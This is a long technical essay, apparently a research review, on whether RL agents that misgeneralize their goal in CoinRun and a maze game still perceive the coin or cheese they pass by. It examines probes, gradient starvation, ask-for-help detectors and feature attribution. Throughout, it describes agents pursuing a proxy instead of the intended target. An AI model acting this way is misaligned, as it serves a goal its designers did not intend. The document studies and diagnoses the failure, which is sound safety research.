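# Whether misgeneralizing RL agents perceive the target they ignore

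## The CoinRun and maze agents, and what it means to perceive a target

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a video game, and receives a numerical reward when it does what its designers want. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Goal misgeneralization is a failure that can appear after training, when the agent still acts capably under new conditions but pursues something other than what earned the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this failure with several game-playing agents. Two of them have become standard cases, one trained to reach a coin and the other to reach a piece of cheese. When the researchers moved the coin or the cheese, the agents tended to run past it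 toward the place where it used to be.

The basic result does not show whether such an agent can tell that the coin is there, and neither does the usual description of it as ignoring the coin or having learned the wrong goal. If nothing inside the agent responds to coins, it would be odd to say that the agent chose the far wall over the coin.

### The two games

CoinRun, a simple platform game, comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues. The game generates each level from a random seed and fills it with fixed and moving obstacles. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Langosco and colleagues used the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games,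 where collecting the coin gives a reward of 10 and nothing else gives any reward. In their standard training levels, the coin is always beside a wall at the right-hand end. The coin is the *target*, the object the designers attached the reward to. The right-hand end is a *proxy* for the target, and a perfect one in training, because an agent that goes to the end of the level always reaches the coin.

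In the maze game, the agent is shown as a mouse and the target is a piece of cheese. As in CoinRun, reaching the target gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Procgen normally puts the cheese on a random square. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. They also trained networks with the cheese placed at random inside a square region at that corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes fifteen such networks, one for each region size from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares, and mainly studies the 5-by-5 network. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. If the cheese is off the path to the corner, the mouse's routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a *decision square*.

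*Moved-target levels* are test levels in which the coin or cheese is somewhere it never appeared in training. On these levels, the CoinRun agent still clears the obstacles and runs to the right-hand end. It often picks up the coin because the coin is often in its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent using the same recipe and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude baseline that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. That is plausible, but the comparison alone can't rule out that the coin slightly attracts the agent.

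In one of their scenes, which is more telling than the percentages, the agent stands at the right-hand wall and jumps up and down indefinitely while the coin lies in view behind it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats the same kind of failure. Its video page has clips, labeled there as cherry-picked, of a CoinRun agent that dodges the monsters, reaches the end of the level without the coin and stays there until time runs out, with a reward of zero.

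The maze results are less uniform. Langosco and colleagues reported that the agent trained with the cheese fixed in the corner goes to the corner and leaves the cheese. The 5-by-5 network goes to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. Mini and colleagues ran it in 5,239 mazes with a decision square and with the cheese outside the training region, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. So "the maze agent ignores the cheese" is a fair summary of only the first network's behaviour.

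### The network

The agents in both games share a design. The network takes a single 64 by 64 pixel colour image as input. It has no memory and receives no earlier frames, so each action depends only on the current image, and the agent cannot respond to a coin that has left the screen. The image passes through a stack of convolutional layers (fifteen in the maze networks, which have 3.5 million parameters). Each layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of activations, called a *channel*, laid out like a coarse map of the image. A channel that tracked coins would have high activation at the coin's position and low activation elsewhere.

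This stack, the trunk, feeds two outputs. The *actor* converts the trunk's activations into a probability for each available action, and the agent samples its next move from those probabilities. The *critic* converts the same activations into one number, an estimate of the reward still to come. Future reward is multiplied by 0.999 for each time step of delay. Ignoring the rescaling of rewards during training, a coin that gives a reward of 10 and lies 100 steps away counts for 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05.

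The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses the critic to correct the actor. The current network plays 256 steps in each of many copies of the game. For every step the algorithm computes an error,

δ = r + 0.999 · V(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward received, V(s) the critic's estimate before the action and V(s′) its estimate afterwards. A positive δ means that the action turned out better than the estimate implied. PPO sums these errors over the steps that follow, with declining weights. It makes an action more likely if the sum is positive and less likely if it is negative, and it limits how far the probabilities can usefully shift in one round. It also moves the critic's estimates towards the rewards that actually followed. Langosco and colleagues ran this procedure on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. After training, the critic's number plays no part in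 the choice of action.

A coin can affect the actor or the critic without affecting the other, even though both draw on the same trunk. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CoinRun whose last hidden layer holds 512 numbers. The value estimate is one weighted sum of these numbers, and the scores for the nine actions are nine other weighted sums. Suppose that the appearance of a coin changes the 512 numbers by a vector d. The value estimate then changes by w·d and the score of action i changes by aᵢ·d, where w holds the critic's weights and aᵢ holds the actor's weights for that action. If w·d is large while aᵢ·d is the same for every action, the value estimate changes a lot but the action probabilities stay the same, since they depend only on differences between scores. The action probabilities can also change while the value estimate stays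 the same. If d is zero, neither output can respond to the coin. So when an actor does not respond to coins, the trunk may still contain information about them, and the critic may still use it.

Langosco and colleagues found that the actor's and critic's outputs conflicted in practice, though over the end wall of CoinRun rather than the coin. When they made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest when the character stood just to the left of it, where the coin had always been in training. But the actor moved the character through the wall in all 114 cases in which the character reached it.

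### From pixels to pursuit

"The agent perceives the coin" can mean several things of very different strength. Five terms, ordered from weakest to strongest, keep them apart.

- *Present in the image.* The coin's pixels are in the frame that the network receives. In the scene with the agent jumping at the wall, the coin is on the screen. In a frame from the start of a long level it may not be, and a network without memory can do nothing about a coin beyond the edge of the picture.
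- *Decodable.* A separately trained classifier can read the coin's presence or position from the network's activations. A researcher might freeze the CoinRun network, record its activations on frames with and without coins, and train a small classifier (a *probe*) to tell the two sets apart. Success would show that the information survives inside the network. It would not show that the network does anything with it, because the probe may have done the work of recognition.
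- *Detected.* Some part of the network itself responds to the coin, largely whatever else is in the image. A channel that becomes active at the coin's position both beside the end wall and on a ledge in mid-level would qualify. A channel that responds only to a coin next to a tall wall would not.
- *Used.* Changing the network's internal signal for the coin changes its action or its value estimate. If a researcher set the coin channel to zero and the critic's estimate fell, the critic would be using the signal, even if the character's movements stayed the same.
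- *Pursued.* The agent changes its route in order to reach the coin. Armstrong and colleagues trained a second agent further on moved-coin levels, with a reward function inferred from unlabelled images and one bit of human feedback. In the situation where the standard agent keeps jumping at the wall, this one turns back and fetches the coin.

Saying that an agent "ignores the coin" means that the coin was in the image and the agent did not pursue it. This leaves open how the network processed the coin. In one possible agent, the early layers discard whatever distinguishes a coin from the scenery, so no probe could recover it. In a second, the information survives across many activations, but no part of the network specifically picks out coins. A third might have a channel that responds cleanly to coins but has almost no effect on the action probabilities or the value estimate. A fourth might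 use the coin, in that the value estimate rises when one comes into view, or the probability of moving right drops from, say, 0.90 to 0.88, which is too little to change the route. All four agents run to the right, pass the coin and end up jumping at the wall.

Video cannot show whether an agent misses the coin because of a perceptual failure or a motivational one. The agent may not detect the coin, or it may detect the coin and go elsewhere, which is a motivational failure in the thin sense that the coin signal carries too little weight in the choice of action. Blindness to a single kind of object can be much harder to notice than a general failure of vision, which is easy to spot. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give an example of a general failure, in which they corrupted an agent's observations by changing the contrast, and they class the result as a loss of capability.

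Hilton and colleagues deliberately made their agent blind to buzzsaws by editing its network's weights to remove its response to them. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. The blindness was noticeable because a buzzsaw ends the level. An agent that doesn't perceive a coin in the middle of a level keeps running, as would an agent that registered the coin and gave it no weight. Saying that the agent has the wrong goal doesn't distinguish these cases, since Shah and colleagues, for instance, define goals by behaviour and require no internal representation of them.

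### Three positions

Langosco and colleagues took no firm position on whether the agent perceives the target it ignores. They wrote that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place "might not recognize the coin" when it lies elsewhere, which suggests a failure of perception, but in the next sentence they named the failure after goals. Three other groups, one before that paper and two after it, have reached conclusions that seem incompatible with one another.

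In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) conclude that the internal state of their CoinRun agent probably "does not represent the coin at all". But Hilton and colleagues report a feature in their CoinRun network that responds strongly to coins and typically raises its value estimate. For the maze, Mini and colleagues hold that the 5-by-5 network tracks the cheese in at least eleven channels but still goes to the corner in many mazes.

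The disagreement has practical consequences. Trinh and colleagues wanted an agent to ask for help when it met something unfamiliar, but a warning system that relies on the agent's internal state cannot react to a misplaced coin if that state contains no information about coins. Mini and colleagues could steer their agent part of the way to places they chose by editing the channels that track the cheese, a method that requires such channels to exist.

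The three groups also studied different networks. Trinh and colleagues trained their own agent on the Procgen version of CoinRun. Mini and colleagues used an existing maze network from Langosco and colleagues. Hilton and colleagues used the original CoinRun, which shows the character's velocity in a corner of the image, and trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers for about 2 billion time steps. They then examined it on levels with the coin in its usual place. The findings of Trinh and of Hilton could both be correct, because a network that detects a coin at the end of a level may fail to detect the same coin on a ledge halfway along.

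## The case that the CoinRun agent does not detect the coin

The simplest argument that the CoinRun agent does not detect the coin relies only on its training levels. The coin is always beside the end wall, so an agent that runs right and survives the obstacles touches it every time. An agent that could also recognize coins would run the same route and collect the same reward of 10. Recognizing the coin would not help the critic either, because its estimate depends on how far away the end of the level is and how dangerous the way there looks. Once the wall is in view, the coin adds no information about these. If recognizing the coin would not improve the agent's actions or the critic's predictions, PPO produces no learning signal that favours it.

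Trinh and colleagues explain their results by arguing that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward. The coin is relevant, since touching it is the only thing in the game that gives any reward, but it is *redundant*, meaning that something else in the image predicts the reward equally well. A redundant feature still attracts a learning signal, at least at first. When an untrained agent first touches the coin by chance, the critic's error is large, the wall and the coin are both on the screen, and the update strengthens the connections from whatever was active, including anything that responds to coins. For this explanation to hold, the network must learn the wall, or a habit of moving right, so much faster that the errors have mostly vanished before it learns much about the coin.

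### Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels

If the network doesn't learn to recognize the coin because doing so is redundant in training, then removing the redundancy should make it learn to. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents on CoinRun, varying how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. To measure lost capability, they counted how often each agent died or got stuck on levels like those it was mostly trained on. On levels with randomly placed coins, they counted how often it missed the coin and went on to the end. Randomizing the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the rate of missed coins, and more randomization reduced it further.

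With the agents' usual training settings of 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, 2% is 2,000 levels and about 4 million steps. On these levels, an agent that runs past the coin reaches the wall without a reward, although the critic's estimate there is high. To predict the reward correctly, the critic now has to distinguish frames with a coin still ahead from frames without one, and PPO can start to correct the actor for leaving a coin behind. A coin detector would reduce these errors, so the training argument implies that one should now develop, and the agents do begin to collect the coin.

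The result is equally consistent with the standard agent already detecting the coin but giving the signal no weight. The 2,000 levels would then only have had to connect an existing detector to the actor. Connecting a detector should take less experience than building one, but 4 million steps may be enough to build one, so the small percentage doesn't show that the agent already had a detector. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave their PPO agents 3 million steps to learn, from images, to reach a coloured shape in an 8-by-8 maze, though their game is simpler than CoinRun, so the comparison is loose. A cleaner test would freeze the standard agent's trunk and train a new part on top of it, using moved-coin levels. If the new part learned to respond to coins, the trunk must already have carried the information.

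One result of the 2% experiment is some evidence against the agent being completely blind to the coin. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The agents that had trained with the coin at the end of every level missed it less often than this base rate implies. Similarly, the agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got the coin slightly more often than a crude baseline. Perhaps a coin in view draws the agent towards it a little. But Langosco and colleagues do not specify which policy produced their base rate, and the gap could also come from a difference in movement between that policy and the trained agents.

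### Whether networks learn redundant features

Before anyone asked whether the CoinRun agent detects the coin, researchers had studied redundant features in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples instead of rewards. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for when a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) formalized the idea.

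The mechanism is easiest to see in the loss function that most classifiers minimize, cross-entropy. For a task with two classes, the loss on one example is

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ),

where m is the network's score in favour of the correct label. The strength with which this example pushes on the weights is 1/(1 + eᵐ). At m = 0, when the network has learned nothing, the push is 0.5. Suppose that one easy feature alone raises m to 5. The push falls to about 0.0067, roughly a seventy-fifth of what it was, and every other feature in the example has to learn from what remains.

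Pezeshki and colleagues show the effect with points on a plane. When the two classes overlapped along the horizontal axis, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the classes were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Neither longer training, standard regularizers, nor a different optimizer changed this.

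Their formal definition compares the network at the end of training under different feature strengths. Write s₁ and s₂ for the strengths of two features in the training data and z₂* for the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

that is, if making feature 1 stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature 2. They prove that this happens when the two features are slightly coupled and feature 1 is the stronger. The proof covers two-class problems with cross-entropy loss, in networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights.

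PPO has no labels, so the theorem applies to CoinRun only by analogy. When PPO reinforces an action that has probability p, the update to that action's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the actor already moves right with probability 0.95, another successful run to the right therefore produces only a twentieth of the full update. The critic's errors shrink too as its predictions improve. The agent also has fewer chances to learn from the coin, because moving right helps throughout a level, while on a long level the coin comes onto the screen only near the end. By then, the actor may already have a strong habit of moving right that detecting the coin could hardly improve.

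Starvation in this sense is a matter of degree. The theorem shows that the response to the weaker feature falls, but not that it falls to zero.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how much of a neglected feature survives. They trained two standard image classifiers on generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. They then froze each network and trained linear probes to read shape, texture and colour from its later layers. They applied the same probes to untrained networks with random weights. Even in these untrained networks, the probes read all three properties above chance, and they read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of one of the networks, AlexNet.

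Training on one property made the others harder to decode than in the untrained network, though they stayed above chance. In AlexNet, they were easiest to decode from the last convolutional layer and harder to decode from the layers after it. In the closest parallel to CoinRun, Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on images where either shape or colour alone was enough to predict the label. Colour could then be decoded almost perfectly, but shape was considerably harder to decode, and in two layers it was harder to decode than in the untrained network. Colour had already been easier to decode than shape before training.

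These results show that training can make a perfectly predictive feature less decodable than it is in a random network, which is a stronger effect than failing to build a detector for it. But shape did not disappear from those networks. If colour is nearly as easy to decode in CoinRun as in these images, the coin's yellow probably survives in the agent's earlier layers, even if later layers lose it. The coin would then be decodable from those earlier layers even if no part of the agent detects it. The results may not carry over to CoinRun, though, because the images showed large objects in clean pictures, while the coin covers a few pixels of a crowded scene.

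In reinforcement learning, Brown and Young trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, some on one object and some on two objects in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The colour and shape of a single training object are perfectly redundant, like the coin and the end wall. An agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, whatever their colour, while one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. When Brown and Young trained the red-diamond agent further on red crosses, its preference for red grew, and it ended up with a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

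They model these results with a value for each feature, which training adjusts until the value of the whole object reaches a target level. In the simplest version, where learning one feature does not spill over to others and all values start at zero, feature 1 ends up with a share of

s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²),

where s₁ and s₂ now measure how salient each feature is to the network. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the end wall were three times as salient as the coin. The wall would then carry nine tenths of the value and the coin one tenth. If the wall already carried the full value before the coin first appeared, the error that drives learning would be zero and the coin would gain nothing. In CoinRun the coin is there from the first level, so the formula points to a small share and not to none.

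Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and they measured which objects the agents pursued without examining what their networks contained. An agent that passes up crosses may still detect them. The results therefore extend the starvation idea to which objects PPO agents pursue, but they don't show whether the agents detect the objects they ignore. The same limit applies to the Pong agents described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which seem to track the ball but in fact rely on the opponent's behaviour.

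Redundancy is a good reason to expect the coin signal to be weak, but much less reason to expect it to be absent. The network that Hilton and colleagues trained also saw coins only at the far right, yet they report a feature in it that responds to coins. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that the coin made no discernible difference to their critic's estimate. Only evidence from inside a particular network can show whether it detects the coin.

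### An agent that can ask for help

Trinh and colleagues looked for such evidence, though finding it was not their original aim. In a paper they presented at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, they examined whether an agent can avoid goal misgeneralization by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations.

Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train a *weak agent* on ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the far right, and an *expert* on levels where the coin had been moved. They then ran the weak agent on 1,000 moved-coin levels, each with a different random seed. At every time step, a rule determined whether the weak agent should ask for help. If it asked, the expert's action replaced its own for that step. Each run earned 10 if the character reached the coin and 0 if it didn't. Because asking for help takes up a supervisor's time, they compared rules at equal rates of asking.

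The first rules used the weak agent's action probabilities. One triggered a request for help whenever the probability of the most likely action fell below a threshold, and another whenever the probabilities were spread too evenly. The thresholds came from the agent's behaviour on its training levels. All five rules of this type did better than no help, with no significant difference among them. But the agent asked for help most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level, although the misplaced coin was the only real novelty.

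Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realize at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending. This is hard to reconcile with their later conclusion. A network can respond to a missing coin only if it responds differently when the coin is there, so under this interpretation the agent does detect coins, at least beside the wall. And if the network has no memory, as in Langosco and colleagues' design, it cannot detect that a level has gone on too long. A simpler explanation avoids both problems. In training, a level ended as soon as the character touched the coin, so the character never stood in the coin's spot. When the coin is moved, the character does stand in that spot, and the unfamiliar position alone could disrupt the action probabilities.

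The lack of requests at the misplaced coin is also ambiguous, because an agent that detected the coin but gave it no weight would also keep its usual confidence.

Trinh and colleagues therefore turned from actions to observations. They used Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs as close as possible to a single point and scores a new input by its distance from that point. They trained one version on the raw game images and another on activations from the penultimate layer of the weak agent's network. A high score triggered a request. They hoped a coin in the middle of a level would raise the score at once.

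The detector that read the agent's activations requested help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between those requests and the appearance of the misplaced coin. This detector earned more reward than the rules based on action probabilities, but only about as much as a rule that requested help at random with a fixed probability at every step. The detector that read raw images barely improved on the action-probability rules.

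That last result weakens any inference from the activations, because the coin is certainly present in the raw images. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it covers too few pixels to stand out. If this kind of detector can miss a coin in its input, its failure to flag the activations is poor evidence that they contain no information about the coin. Testing for anomalies is also a problem because the weak agent saw a coin at the end of every training level it completed, so activity in a coin channel would be familiar to the detector. Mid-level ledges would be familiar too. Only the combination of coin and ledge is new, and the detector could miss it even if the agent detected coins perfectly.

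### Two helpers trained on the moved-coin levels

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers with PPO on the moved-coin levels themselves, an advantage no deployed system would have. At each step, a helper chose whether the weak agent or the expert would act. One helper received the game image, and the other received the weak agent's activations. The second setup resembles the frozen-trunk test because it trains something new on top of a network that was trained only on levels with the coin at the wall.

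Both helpers did far better than all the earlier rules, and even better than the expert playing alone. They differed in when they asked.

| Helper | Steps with a request, coin present | Steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Image helper | 11.4% | 0% |
| Activation helper | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The image helper consistently called on the expert when a coin appeared in mid-level, and never without one. The activation helper's calls seemed unrelated to the coin's position. It tended to call on the expert near ledges, where the character has to decide whether to jump and how far. Trinh and colleagues found that a sizable share of the coins in the helpers' training data lay on ledges. Calling on the expert there is therefore a good strategy for a helper with no information about coins, because the expert can then steer the character onto the right landing. They conclude that the agent's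 internal state does not represent the coin, and that this is why the rules based on its action probabilities and activations had failed.

The comparison between the helpers is the best evidence in the paper. With PPO, the image helper learned to find the coin, while the activation helper learned to find ledges. The image helper could have learned the ledge strategy too, since ledges are also visible in the image. The natural explanation is that the coin is harder to detect from the activations than from the pixels. In the extreme case, the activations would contain no information about the coin.

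The training argument also explains why the helper can't easily distinguish a coin signal that is harder to get from one that is absent. The activation helper learned from reward alone, as the weak agent had. Once it earned high rewards by asking for help near ledges, it had little left to gain from using the coin. A helper can neglect a coin signal in its activations because ledges serve nearly as well, just as an agent can neglect a coin plainly visible in its images because the wall serves as well. The expert made this easier still because it had trained on moved coins and could find them by itself, so the helper only needed to hand over control when the choice of action mattered.

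The activation helper's request rates pose a further difficulty. It made requests more than twice as often with the coin absent as with it present. The two rates would be about equal if the requests were unrelated to the coin and to anything that tends to accompany it, so something in the activations distinguished the two sets of frames at least roughly.

The helper may be responding to something in the activations other than the coin. Frames with and without a coin tend to come from different parts of a level. Early in a long level the coin has not yet come into view, and later the character may have left it behind. If the activations carry information about the scenery or about progress through the level, the helper could ask more often in places that happen to have no coin. Ledges alone do not explain the gap. If many coins lie on ledges, a helper that asks near ledges would seem likely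 to ask more often with a coin in view, though perhaps most requests came on the approach, before the coin had scrolled onto the screen. Trinh and colleagues do not break the rates down by position, so we can't tell from their numbers whether the gap comes from a faint coin signal or a difference in surroundings. Testing pairs of frames that were identical except for the coin would remove the ambiguity.

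The choice of layer also matters, and Trinh and colleagues read only the penultimate one. Information missing from that layer cannot affect the outputs computed from it, so it is a sensible place to study behaviour but a poor place to test whether any part of the network detects the coin. In Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNet classifiers, features that the task did not need were easiest to read from the last convolutional layer and harder to read from later layers. A channel in the middle of the weak agent could respond to coins wherever they appear and leave little trace in the penultimate layer.

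A supervised probe, which Trinh and colleagues do not report, would have been a more direct test. It would have been trained with a correct answer for every frame, whereas the helper was trained on a reward that came at most once per level. The probe would have relied on ledges only if they predicted coins, and a balanced set of frames would have removed that correlation. Success would have shown only that the coin was decodable, but failure at every layer would have been much stronger evidence that the agent does not detect the coin than a helper's preference for ledges. Trinh and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than their experiment supports. It shows only that a helper trained on reward did not learn to use any information about the coin in one agent's late activations.

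All four authors later worked on a larger benchmark. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested requests for help in 19 environments, including simple grid worlds, eleven Procgen games and simulated robot arms. They again trained helpers directly on the test conditions and varied the helpers' inputs. In 15 of the 19 environments, helpers given the raw observation did better than those given only the agent's hidden activations or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone does not acquire useful, easily extractable information about its own uncertainty. Deep-SVDD also did poorly, and in 10 environments simple rules based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed it.

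The benchmark trains its CoinRun agents on easy levels and tests them on hard ones without moving the coin, so it does not repeat the coin test. But helpers that depend on an agent's activations are at a disadvantage in many of its tasks where nobody has separated the target from a proxy, such as stacking blocks of unfamiliar colours. Some of the 2024 contrast between the two CoinRun helpers may therefore reflect how hard it is to learn from another network's late activations, whatever they contain about coins.

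## The case that the CoinRun agent detects the coin

The evidence that a CoinRun agent can detect the coin comes from the middle of a network, not from the late activations that Trinh and colleagues gave to their helper. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues searched the third of their network's five convolutional layers for features that affected the critic's estimate, and one of those they found responds strongly to coins. A year later, the team that first moved the coin applied the same tools to moved-coin levels and could no longer find a clean coin feature. Hilton replied that the detector might respond less to a moved coin, or that later layers might give its response less weight.

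### Dividing the value estimate among features

Only the coin gives any reward, so Hilton and colleagues treat the critic's value estimate as the probability of completing the level, discounted for the steps still to go. An estimate of 95% could mean certain success in about 51 steps, or a quicker but riskier finish. To find out what produces the estimate, they used *attribution*, a calculation of how much each input contributes to an output. Here the output was the value estimate and the inputs were the activations of the third convolutional layer.

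Write the estimate as V(x) = F(A(x)), where x is the image, A is the network up to the chosen layer and F is everything after it. A simple way to score an activation is to multiply it by the slope of F, meaning how fast the estimate rises as that activation rises. This goes wrong when an effect has levelled off. Suppose, as a toy case, that

F(c, w) = 0.80 + 0.10 · min(c, 1) + 0.03 · w,

where c is the activation of a coin channel and w that of a wall channel, and that an image gives c = 2 and w = 1. The estimate is 0.93. Raising c above 1 changes nothing, so the slope at c = 2 is zero and the simple score gives the coin no credit. Yet without the coin the estimate would fall to 0.83.

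Hilton and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients, which avoids this problem. It scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual values and averages the slope along the way:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(α · A(x)) dα,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the toy case, the coin's slope is 0.10 for the first half of the way and zero for the second half, which averages to 0.05. Multiplied by the activation of 2, this gives the coin 0.10. The wall gets 0.03. Together they make 0.13, exactly the gap between 0.93 and the 0.80 that F gives when both activations are zero. The attributions always add up like this, to V(x) − F(0). In practice, Hilton and colleagues approximated the average using ten points along the way.

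The result is one number for every channel at every position in the frame, which is too much to read. To condense it, they sampled a few thousand frames and built a table with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each of the layer's 32 channels. They then applied *non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF), which approximates a table M by a product W · H of two smaller tables without negative entries. Each row of H is a weighted mixture of channels, which they treat as one feature, and W gives the amount of each feature at each position. Attributions can be negative, so they first separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them. Most of the resulting features were close to single channels.

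They also tried factorizing the activations. Factorizing attributions instead favours features that affect the critic's output over features that are merely active.

They named each feature by finding the frames and positions where it responded most strongly, cutting out the surrounding image patches and looking at what the patches had in common. When they reduced the attributions to four features, they labeled them buzzsaw obstacle, coin, enemy moving left, and agent or enemy moving right. The coin was therefore one of the four features that best accounted for this critic's estimates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network has no use for a redundant object. Coins also usually received positive attributions, as expected if a coin in view meant that the end of the level was near.

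### The coin feature and a false alarm

Hilton and colleagues made a more detailed picture of the coin feature by finding, for each position on the screen, the frame in which the feature responded most strongly there. The left half of the picture is mostly blank. On ordinary levels a coin never appears there, because the game keeps the character at the centre of the screen and the level ends when the character touches the coin. The exception is the top left corner, where the original CoinRun paints the character's velocity as two grey squares. The coin feature also responds strongly when the square for horizontal velocity is white, which means the character is running right at full speed.

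So even on ordinary levels the feature isn't purely a coin detector. The overlap need not cause errors, since later layers can treat a response in the corner differently from one further right. The wall is a bigger problem for interpretation, because every coin in these frames lay beside one at the end of a level. A feature that responds to coins anywhere and one that responds only to coins beside walls would be most active on the same patches, and a researcher would label both "coin".

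A mistake by the critic also suggests that the agent detects the coin. Hilton and colleagues looked for steps where the outcome differed unusually from the critic's predictions, using the same summed errors that PPO uses in training. In one case, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step and then fell back. They traced the jump to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which the network had responded to as if it were a coin. If the whole jump reflected distance, it would correspond to the end of the level moving from 51 steps away to 20.

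No coin was there, so some other advantage of being near a coin can't explain the jump in the critic's value estimate. Something with roughly a coin's colour and shape was enough to cause it. But the shape was also next to a wall, so the false alarm is equally consistent with a detector for coins and a detector for coins beside walls.

They also found a similar error that lowered the estimate from 94% to 85% for one step. The character, coloured grey-blue, was crouching against a mottled background, and the network responded as if to a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

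Both errors suggest that the network recognizes objects by crude visual cues. Hilton and colleagues suspect that it picks out small configurations of pixels, which is enough in a game with only a few kinds of object. Attribution is also very concentrated. In one frame, the ten strongest combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution. A detector that relies on a few yellow pixels and their immediate surroundings could work perfectly in training and still depend on the wall.

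Hilton and colleagues knew that the coin and the wall are redundant, and they illustrate the effect on the critic with a small example. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions give the same estimate on ordinary levels, so those levels don't determine how much weight the coin gets. An attribution measured on them can therefore be large but of little use for predicting what will happen when the coin and the wall are separated. On a moved-coin level, the first solution would raise the estimate by 1 point at the coin and 1 at the wall, while the second would raise it by 3 at the coin and lower it by 1 at the wall.

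### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

A feature with a convincing label may still have no effect on what the agent does. To check this, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer receive a chosen feature. If v is the feature's direction, a list of 32 numbers with one per channel, then the matrix

P = I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by P. Because v was close to a single channel, this nearly amounted to cutting that channel's connections to the next layer.

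They made one edit for buzzsaws and another for enemies moving left, and ran each network on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original network on levels with invisible buzzsaws, to see the effect of complete blindness to them. The table gives the percentage of levels that each network failed, by cause.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
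| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly caused the expected failures. The smaller rise in collisions with enemies moving right may come from enemies that changed direction. Hilton and colleagues had selected the features by their effect on the critic's value estimate, but removing one made the agent run into things, so the actor relied on it too.

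The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, raising buzzsaw failures by about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did. When Hilton and colleagues repeated the procedure, they couldn't get beyond roughly 50% blindness without harming other abilities. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws, and the same could be true of coins, so another part of the network might respond to a moved coin even if the labelled coin feature did not.

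Hilton and colleagues reported no such edit for the coin. If they had made one and counted failures on ordinary levels, they would probably have seen no effect, because the coin lies on the way to the wall. They would have needed to compare value estimates or action probabilities with and without the edit. The buzzsaw intervention shows that the buzzsaw feature affects behaviour, whereas the evidence for the coin is an attribution and a false alarm, both of which concern the critic.

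### Diverse levels and interpretable features

Hilton and colleagues found the other layers of their network much harder to interpret. They noticed that the third layer mostly locates objects, whose positions are what CoinRun randomizes from one game level to the next. This led them to the *diversity hypothesis*, that features people can interpret tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level. They reasoned that people can usually interpret a feature only if it is fairly general, and that training does not favor general features when the network can succeed by memorizing.

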